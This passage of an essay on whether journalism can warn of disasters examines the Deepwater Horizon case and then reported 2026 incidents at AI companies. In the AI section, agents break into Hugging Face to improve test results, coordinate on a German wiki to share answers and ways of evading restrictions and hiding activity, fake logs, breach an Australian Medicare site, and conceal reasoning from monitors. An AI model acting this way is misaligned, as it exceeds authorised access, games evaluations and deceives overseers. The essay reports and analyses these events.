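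A fairer study would start from a list of accidents that does not depend on press coverage. Researchers could take every accident that the Chemical Safety Board has investigated and search newspaper archives for the five years before each one. That would give the share of accidents that no newspaper had warned about. To measure false alarms, they would need to start from published warnings and find out what happened to each plant or product.

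### The Deepwater Horizon as a test

The blowout on 20 April 2010 killed 11 workers and released about four million barrels of oil. The rig's crew were sealing a new well, Macondo, so that BP could return to it later. CSB's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes how the cement at the bottom failed and the crew misread the test that should have revealed this. They then removed the heavy drilling fluid holding back the oil and gas, which rose for almost an hour before anyone noticed. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, did not seal the well.

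Enda found that little had appeared in print in recent years about the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling, apart from a sex scandal. Several reporters contacted the agency regularly, but none covered it full time. Critics had long called it too close to the oil industry, according to KPBS's *Offshore Drilling Regulator Under Scrutiny After Spill* (2010), but Congress took little interest. The loss of the Montara well off Australia in August 2009 was also public. Its cement had failed, as the Deepwater Horizon well's later did, and Halliburton had supplied the cement for both.

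The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that a consultant had told the agency six years earlier that blowout preventers might not work in deep water. The agency required no changes. It also accepted a spill plan from BP that listed walruses as inhabitants of the Gulf of Mexico. SEJ's *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study* noted after the blowout that the agency had exempted BP's drilling from a detailed environmental review in April 2009. A reporter who knew something about drilling might have written a good story from these documents in 2009.

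The companies had more specific warnings. In December 2009 oil and gas flowed up a well onto a North Sea rig owned by Transocean, which also owned the Deepwater Horizon. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) quotes investigators who thought the incident "eerily foretold" the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Even inside the industry, the Chemical Safety Board found obstacles to sharing such lessons, both within companies and between them.

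Members of the rig's crew could have called a reporter, but none seems to have done so. In a survey of the crew in March 2010, five weeks before the blowout, 46 percent felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Fear may not be the whole explanation, because the survey also indicated that Transocean's crews probably did not know all the hazards they faced. A reporter would also have had difficulty getting company documents, since Transocean resisted even the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas until a federal court ordered it to comply in 2013.

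The authority was neither able nor willing to act. The agency both regulated and promoted offshore drilling. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) quotes William Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, as saying that inspectors had "failed utterly" to keep up with the technology. The agency already had the consultant's warning about blowout preventers, so a story about it would have amplified a known warning. The political climate was also unfavourable, since President Obama had announced plans to expand offshore drilling shortly before the blowout. Enda suspects that an article on the agency's conflict of interest would have run deep inside the newspaper and changed nothing.

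The case therefore fits the six conditions but supports them only weakly. So many of the conditions were absent that we cannot tell which mattered most, and an unwilling regulator might have been enough by itself. Hindsight also makes the documents look more alarming than they would have in 2009, since the agency must have held similar papers about many wells that never blew out.

A warning about deep-water drilling in general could have appeared years earlier, but it would have resembled the New Orleans series, which was accurate but easy to put off acting on. A warning about the Macondo well in particular was possible only shortly before the blowout. The cement repeatedly failed Halliburton's laboratory tests between February and April 2010. Someone who had seen the results could have told a reporter, but the reporter might not have confirmed them in time, since Gates needed about four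 months to confirm a single number.

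## What reporting has revealed about AI companies

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is a *frontier AI developer*, one of the few companies that train the most capable models. During 2026, its agents broke into other organizations' computers and filled other people's web pages with messages. Journalists exposed some of this, and victims, volunteers and a prime minister exposed much of the rest.

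These agents act on computers that OpenAI doesn't own, so outsiders can sometimes find evidence of a failure without help from inside the company. Two earlier stories about AI companies relied on leaked documents.

### Leaked documents in 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Former employees knew this before the report, and one, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was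 releasing them from the agreements.

The story made it easier for former employees to talk about a dangerous model, though it was not about one itself. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator took up the subject in August 2024, asking Altman about contracts that might stop staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators.

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta staff had written and approved the rules, so many people inside the company knew about them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked. The change therefore came before publication, as Protess and colleagues found with many official reforms. Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations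 with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them.

These stories were fairly easy to check because each was based on a document that the company could confirm or deny. But a rule book shows only what a company permits, so Reuters could not learn from it how many children had had such conversations.

### The Hugging Face breach

Reporters played little part in the first major disclosure of 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to improve their results on a test of hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, and Fortune (2026) was the first to report this.

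Hugging Face had its own evidence, so it did not have to wait for OpenAI. It also had customers to warn. According to the law firm Steptoe, Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its logs and recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents.

OpenAI explained the affair in stages. John Schulman, a co-founder who has since left the company, called for a detailed transcript of what the agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI planned to release more details but had not said when. At a security conference on 6 August, its executives revealed that agents in training had been leaving notes for one another since May. Later that month, OpenAI briefly paused some training to add safety measures.

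The company also let in three outside reviewers, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that OpenAI had dictated these terms. Unlike official accident investigators, these reviewers could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

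In a letter to Altman that draws on the published reports, Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, writes that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, twelve days before the break-in, and again on 5 July, but the tests continued.

### The German wiki

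On 4 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website, in a story Geo News reprinted as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). The site, DseWiki, is a reference work for programmers that anyone can edit. Agents had made more than 15,000 edits to it, using it as a message board to share answers to the tasks OpenAI had set them and advice on getting around the company's restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

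A moderator of DseWiki was the first person known to have noticed that agents were editing the site. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the decade before an agent first managed to write to it on 24 May. The moderator spotted the traffic in June and began deleting pages, but the agents kept editing. On 21 June someone browsed the site from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the editing stopped the next day.

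Nothing reached the public for another two months. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found the edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them. Anyone could then read what the agents had written without relying on the researchers or Reuters to describe it accurately.

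It was harder to establish whose agents they were. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but an agent or a prankster can choose any name. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI's network were better evidence, especially because the edits stopped right after them. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, the researchers still had to make educated guesses, including that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The company later confirmed that they did.

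Reuters added an account of how OpenAI had handled the matter, which the edit history could not show. Two people familiar with it said that company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more closely at such activity but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

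OpenAI denied this last charge. A spokesperson said that its legal team had not discouraged investigation, that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith.

Outsiders can check part of the insiders' account. The visits of 21 June came almost eleven weeks before the story, so somebody at OpenAI had probably seen the wiki by then, which fits the claim that officials had known for weeks. But outsiders cannot tell from a network address who visited or whether they told anyone senior. The claim that lawyers resisted a wider inquiry comes from unnamed people and has been flatly denied. Four sources are better than one, provided they did not all hear it from the same colleague, but it would take internal messages or testimony to settle the question.

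Later accounts made a more serious accusation than Reuters' four sources, who had described resistance to a wider investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, wrote three days afterwards that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet.

Gates had given Boeing time to reply, but Reuters and the researchers refused OpenAI's request to see the report before publication. Seeing it early would have let OpenAI correct mistakes, but the company could also have published its own version first. OpenAI had evidently seen some of the material by the day before publication. It disputed a security expert's view that the agents' efforts to tamper with the site were attempted hacking.

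The story appeared 103 days after the first edit and 74 days after the last, too late to protect the wiki. The harm there was small, mainly a nuisance for a moderator, and the incident mattered more as a sign of what the agents might do elsewhere. If the moderator had called a reporter on 21 June and the reporter had somehow published at once, readers would have learned that OpenAI's agents were coordinating against the company's wishes. That would have been 18 days before other agents broke into Hugging Face.

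That warning might not have prevented the breach. Nothing on the wiki pointed to Hugging Face, and researchers think different groups of agents were responsible. OpenAI also let its tests continue after its own security systems raised alarms. Still, in both cases agents built a shared message board to help one another cheat on tests, and an outside expert who knew about the first case might have asked whether OpenAI was running other tests in the same way.

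Reuters detected the incident for the public, and apparently for Congress. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI in August about other unauthorised activity, and the company's reply, dated 31 August, mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. The reply did not describe these activities or say how many there were, as Casar complained two days before the Reuters story. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 4 September, Reuters was amplifying a warning that European officials already had.

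### More sites

Volunteers began looking for other affected websites within hours of the story. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, gave the published messages to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that the group he belongs to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gave a slightly lower figure. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported more than ten sites, based on six independent investigations, and said the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

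The investigators mostly matched text or usernames from the German wiki with identical ones posted elsewhere at about the same time. Some looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites. This is reasonable evidence for a core set of sites. But most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

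Publicity also attracts weaker reports, as it did with Firestone's tires, because people who have read about rogue agents will mistake ordinary spam for their work. Matching exact strings of text guards against this fairly well, but it will miss any agents that behaved differently from those on the German wiki.

### OpenAI's new rules on disclosure

OpenAI confirmed the wiki affair on 5 September, the day after the story, but did not say what it had known or when. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote. *Misalignment* means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected the security of both companies, but regarded the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in technical papers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create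 a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

This defence has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed a standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither description well, and reports under the code go to officials rather than the public.

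The argument is weaker for the people whose site the agents used, because a moderator in Germany cannot learn from a general paper on misalignment where thousands of edits are coming from. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately.

OpenAI published its new rules on 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains how they work. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

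OpenAI disclosed six incidents at the same time, the earliest from October 2025. Its models had concealed mistakes, invented missing data, used other people's leaked credentials and put files on public websites without asking. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was disclosing the incidents voluntarily.

The reporting very probably caused this change, or at least brought it forward, because OpenAI promised the rules in the same statement that admitted the wiki affair. If the rules had applied to the wiki from Monday 22 June, the day after the visits from OpenAI's network, OpenAI would have had to make the affair public by 30 June under the six-day limit, or by about 9 July, the day of the Hugging Face break-in, under the twelve-day limit.

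Neither deadline may have applied in practice. The slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, and most of the cases that made news, including the German wiki and Hugging Face, involved third parties. OpenAI can issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations may also delay the details. The firm deadlines therefore suit incidents that stay inside the company, which outsiders are least likely to discover.

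On 5 October, less than three weeks after the rules came out, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported more such activity. It said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) stresses that Wikimedia discovered the activity, and that OpenAI apparently learned from outside the company what its software was doing. A disclosure rule cannot help with incidents that the company hasn't noticed.

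Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models breached other organizations' systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. An incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute describes tests in which agents running mostly on an Anthropic model turned a public web page into a message board. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to Anthropic in response to its disclosures. A company that reports its own failures can easily look worse than one that says nothing, so reporters who count incidents should allow for this.

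### The Medicare portal and other government websites

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of which was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next.

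OpenAI was the first to notice the breach, though not quickly. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, to report a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. They spent several days confirming the flaw, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it.

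The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September after a phone call with Altman. In ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. OpenAI replied that its models had taken actions it did not intend. The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and opened an inquiry. It said that the agent had not accessed any personal information, and the deputy prime minister said that what it did access was not particularly sensitive.

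Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, but the government documents put it between four and five in the morning on 19 June. The documents are probably right, since they are more detailed and officials had more time to prepare them. It was then still 18 June in California and New York, so Albanese may have named the wrong month. Australians heard of the breach 97 days after it happened if the documents are right, or 68 days after if Albanese is.

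Journalists contributed mainly after the announcement. They obtained OpenAI's email, whose dry wording helps explain why nobody hurried. The rest of the correspondence came out on 23 November because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for it. It contains facts that neither OpenAI nor the government had much reason to volunteer. It supports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI, which waited about four weeks between recording the breach and sending the email. But it also shows that there was a delay within the government and that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

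The *New York Times* reported on 25 September that OpenAI's agents had also tried to get into American government websites. Outside researchers had described one American case sixteen days earlier. Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had collected access codes other people had left exposed online and used them to take figures from an FBI crime statistics site. The researchers emphasised that the statistics were public and that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database, which a headline about agents and the FBI could easily suggest.

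The table compares how long the main events of 2026 took to become public.

| Event | Began | Earliest sign that OpenAI knew | Became public | Delay | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May | 21 June | 4 September | 103 days | Researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Alarms from 27 June | 16 July | 7 days | Hugging Face |
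| OpenAI's six incidents | From October 2025 | Unclear | 16 September | Up to 11 months | OpenAI |

Hugging Face, which had noticed the intrusion into its systems and could investigate it, made by far the quickest disclosure. Services Australia had also been broken into but did not know until OpenAI told it. Reporters were slower than Hugging Face, but without the researchers and Reuters, the public might never have heard about the wiki.

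### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating far more cases than anyone had disclosed. Unnamed sources gave the figure of tens of thousands and expected it to grow.

The sources counted as an *incident* any occasion on which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting past restrictions, leaving a sandbox (a sealed environment for testing), taking over a website or trying to avoid monitoring. The total included both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. In some of those tests, the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents had done no known harm outside the company.

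This is much broader than what people usually mean by a security incident. By the same standard, an aircraft maker would have to count every part that its engineers deliberately broke in laboratory tests.

A figure that Anthropic published for its Claude Opus 5.5 model shows how such a total can arise. In tests designed so that the model could not complete the task without leaving its sandbox, it tried to leave in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, a company that carried out a million such runs would record 15,000 attempts. Doubling the number of runs would double the number of incidents, even though the model was no more dangerous. Companies do carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, although most are probably less provocative.

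Dowie's death toll for the Pinto was wrong, but nothing suggests that this total is. Without the number of runs, though, outsiders can't tell whether tens of thousands of cases is a lot. They also can't separate cases where a model requested a forbidden file in a test from cases where one broke into a government website. A more useful count would include only cases that affected someone outside the company and compare them with the amount of work the agents had done.

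Outsiders could not check the total because the records belong to the companies and the sources were anonymous. OpenAI did not dispute the total in its reply. A spokesperson said that people wanted to know AI companies were developing AI safely, and that OpenAI was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Because the article included this statement, it cannot have caused the pause. The disclosures of the preceding days are a more likely cause, including OpenAI's admission that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

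### Reports of opinion

Logs or documents can in principle confirm a story about a break-in, but other stories report what people in the industry think. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

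OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees were worried.

An outsider can test only part of such a story. Two dozen people are enough to show that the worry exists, but not how common it is, because they were not a random sample, some of them worked elsewhere, and the two companies employ thousands. An anonymous staff survey could show how common the view is, but even a majority could be wrong, since they are predicting how future models will behave. Readers also cannot tell whether a particular source works on safety tests or has only heard about them secondhand. Sources have good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists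 media leaks among its examples of misconduct.

The article also contained factual claims, which are easier to assess. One was that the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. There is public evidence for this, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Another was that the most advanced models conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. In OpenAI's published tests, the written reasoning of its Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, which supports a milder version of this claim. The stronger claim, that some internal models invent a false chain of reasoning to satisfy their monitors, rests on the article's unnamed sources.

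A reporter can still use employees' fears to decide where to look, as Gates did with those of FAA employees, but then needs something to check. At an AI company, this might be the result of a containment test on an unreleased model, along with the number of runs and a description of the task. Anthropic published such a figure for Opus 5.5 when it released the model. If a company never releases a model, a reporter would probably have to get the figure from an employee.

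## Whether reporting on AI companies meets the conditions

Reporting on AI companies meets two of the six conditions for an early warning and partly meets the other four. Skilled people are watching these companies, and large news organizations can afford to publish what they find. But the law gives insiders little protection for talking to reporters, and most of the useful records are secret. It is also unclear which authority would act on a warning, and whether the worst failures would give any sign beforehand.

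### Insiders

Reporting on AI companies partly meets the first condition. People at these companies are unusually willing to talk to reporters, but no American law clearly protects them when they do.

By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (Jamaica Observer, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless". Several of the Boeing insiders spoke publicly only after people had died, whereas these employees are speaking before the disaster they fear. However, they have mostly given general warnings, and a reporter needs to know which model did what, and when.

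Employees can be fired for sharing such details. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not describe the information or say who had received it.

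Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the non-profit it had invited to review the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang's case seems different. She said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which a fault in OpenAI's systems had made accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. These last two claims come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch and two co-authors (2026), who help AI whistleblowers and openly side with the researchers.

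Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than a policy allows while doing his job as he understands it, and a company can enforce the policy more strictly against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI made a similar accusation in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a memo he had written on security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

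From what either side has said, the 2026 dispute was about contact with safety organizations rather than reporters. But an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outside reviewers will expect at least as much trouble for talking to a reporter. The three researchers feared that their dismissals had discouraged others at OpenAI from speaking freely. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since Axios found more than two dozen people to describe the mood at OpenAI and Anthropic less than two months later. The dismissals may have done more to discourage leaks of documents, which a company can trace more easily than a conversation.

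Employees also have money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI withdrew those terms after Vox exposed them, and it also set up an anonymous hotline for staff (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). But ordinary confidentiality agreements were a separate obstacle. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

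The main American law on the subject is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a violation of the act to the authorities. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents can also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, whether to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act. The act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the act also forbids contracts that would stop these employees from going to the listed recipients. Those recipients do not include the press, so a company can still forbid its staff to talk to reporters.

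The act defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw the German wiki in June 2026 and worried about what the agents might do next could hardly have shown such a risk. The act does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the act treats a developer as large. The prospect of an employee suing for damages may be a greater deterrent. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that late amendments had narrowed the group of people the act protects.

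European law gives more protection to a source who wants to talk to a reporter. The EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. The directive protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act on their report, normally within three months, or who reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only people whose work falls under European law, and most of the people who train the largest models probably work in California or London.

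Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals. The act would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press. In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Chris Coons offered an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. Even if Congress passes these protections, reporters' sources will need anonymity, as Gates's sources at the FAA did.

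### Evidence that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check what agents do on other people's computers, but they can see very little of what happens inside the companies that train them. The second condition is also partly met.

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone may soon die or be seriously injured, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Reporters would want these records, but the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the text available from Counsel Stack.

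| Record under SB 53 | Who receives it | What the public can get |
|---|---|---|
| Company's incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized, combined information once a year |
| Company's summary of the risks of using its models internally | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests |
| Employee's warning of a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authority or the company | Exempt from records requests |
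| Large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk | Anyone | Published on the company's website |

Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. An incident that a company reported in January 2026 would become public about a year later, without the company's name. Reporters can't request the original reports the way Guyette requested Flint's water tests.

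Many incidents don't have to be reported at all. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The act covers four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this leads to harm
- harm from a catastrophic risk
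- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to make it do so.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so deception is the closest fit. METR found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. But it would be hard to show that faking the logs materially increased the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

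This narrow definition also weakens the protection for whistleblowers. If OpenAI had no duty to report the breach, an employee who told the attorney general about it would not have been reporting a violation. The employee might still have been protected if they reasonably but mistakenly believed that OpenAI was breaking the law, but few people would want to rely on that.

In September 2025, a small newsroom reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) that California had limited the reporting of hacks to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential harm. This warning about the law was accurate and came about nine months before the Hugging Face breach, but California did not change the definition in time.

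There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Officials who received thousands of trivial reports might overlook a serious one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, supports the law's approach but says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. After the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

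An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had an interest in being right, but the audits would at least have created records that did not depend on a company's goodwill.

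Records are no easier to get elsewhere. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission and national authorities, both of which must protect trade secrets. The Commission did not confirm that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki until after Reuters had exposed the affair. The American government has a voluntary framework that gives it access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Reporters therefore can't easily find out what the government tests for or whether a model has done badly.

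Companies' required disclosures can still be useful, because anyone can compare them with what the companies promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. This may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A reporter can check such a claim without a leak or much technical knowledge. A missing assessment gives the public less reason to think a model is safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

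The best evidence of 2026 came from traces the agents left, such as the edits on the German wiki and the logs at Hugging Face. These were better than most of what reporters had on Boeing or the Pinto, because outsiders held the originals and could examine them without the company's permission. But agents leave such traces only when they get out of the company's systems, so outsiders would find none from a model that behaved dangerously in a well-sealed test.

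### The skill to check it

The third condition is met, largely because of outside researchers. Some reporters now specialize in the subject. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy, Drew (2026) and Jared Perlo of NBC News discuss covering AI companies, which both have done for years. Neither is likely to have as much experience with the industry as Gates had with aerospace, but the companies they cover are also young.

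A reporter can meet this condition with the help of a skilled adviser, and reporters covering AI companies have many to choose from. Outside researchers and volunteers did most of the technical work on the German wiki and the other affected sites, whereas Gates had to search for people who understood flight controls and were willing to talk about Boeing.

Many of these advisers work for AI safety organizations, which may get more attention and donations when AI seems more dangerous. Like the experts who were helping to sue Ford, they are well informed and often right, but they have a stake in the outcome. Publishing the raw evidence, as the researchers did with the wiki, helps answer doubts about their motives.

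Reporters can also test a released model themselves, which works well for common faults but not for rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A reporter who gives it 100 tasks has only a 1 percent chance of seeing this, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance. The developer can routinely run that many tests and has all the records.

Testing a released model would not have revealed the main failures of 2026, because the agents were in training or internal tests when they broke into Hugging Face and took over the wiki. Skilled outsiders can study such agents only if the company lets them in. OpenAI did admit reviewers from METR and Redwood Research who had the skill to judge how well its safeguards had worked and how well it had investigated the breach, but Mission Local notes that they agreed not to examine either question.

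### Money and independence

Large news organizations have enough money and independence to investigate AI companies, so the fourth condition is met for now. But their financial ties to those companies are growing.

The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, tracks these ties. Its October 2026 article in Columbia Journalism Review, *Who Wins, Who Sues, Who Pays the Price*, shows how complicated they have become. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits, including 29 journalism organizations. A week later, the publisher of *USA Today* sued OpenAI for more than $250 million over copyright. A group of Canadian news organizations sued Anthropic, and Google signed licensing deals with more than 400 publications. A publisher can sue one AI company while selling its articles to a second and taking a grant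 from a third.

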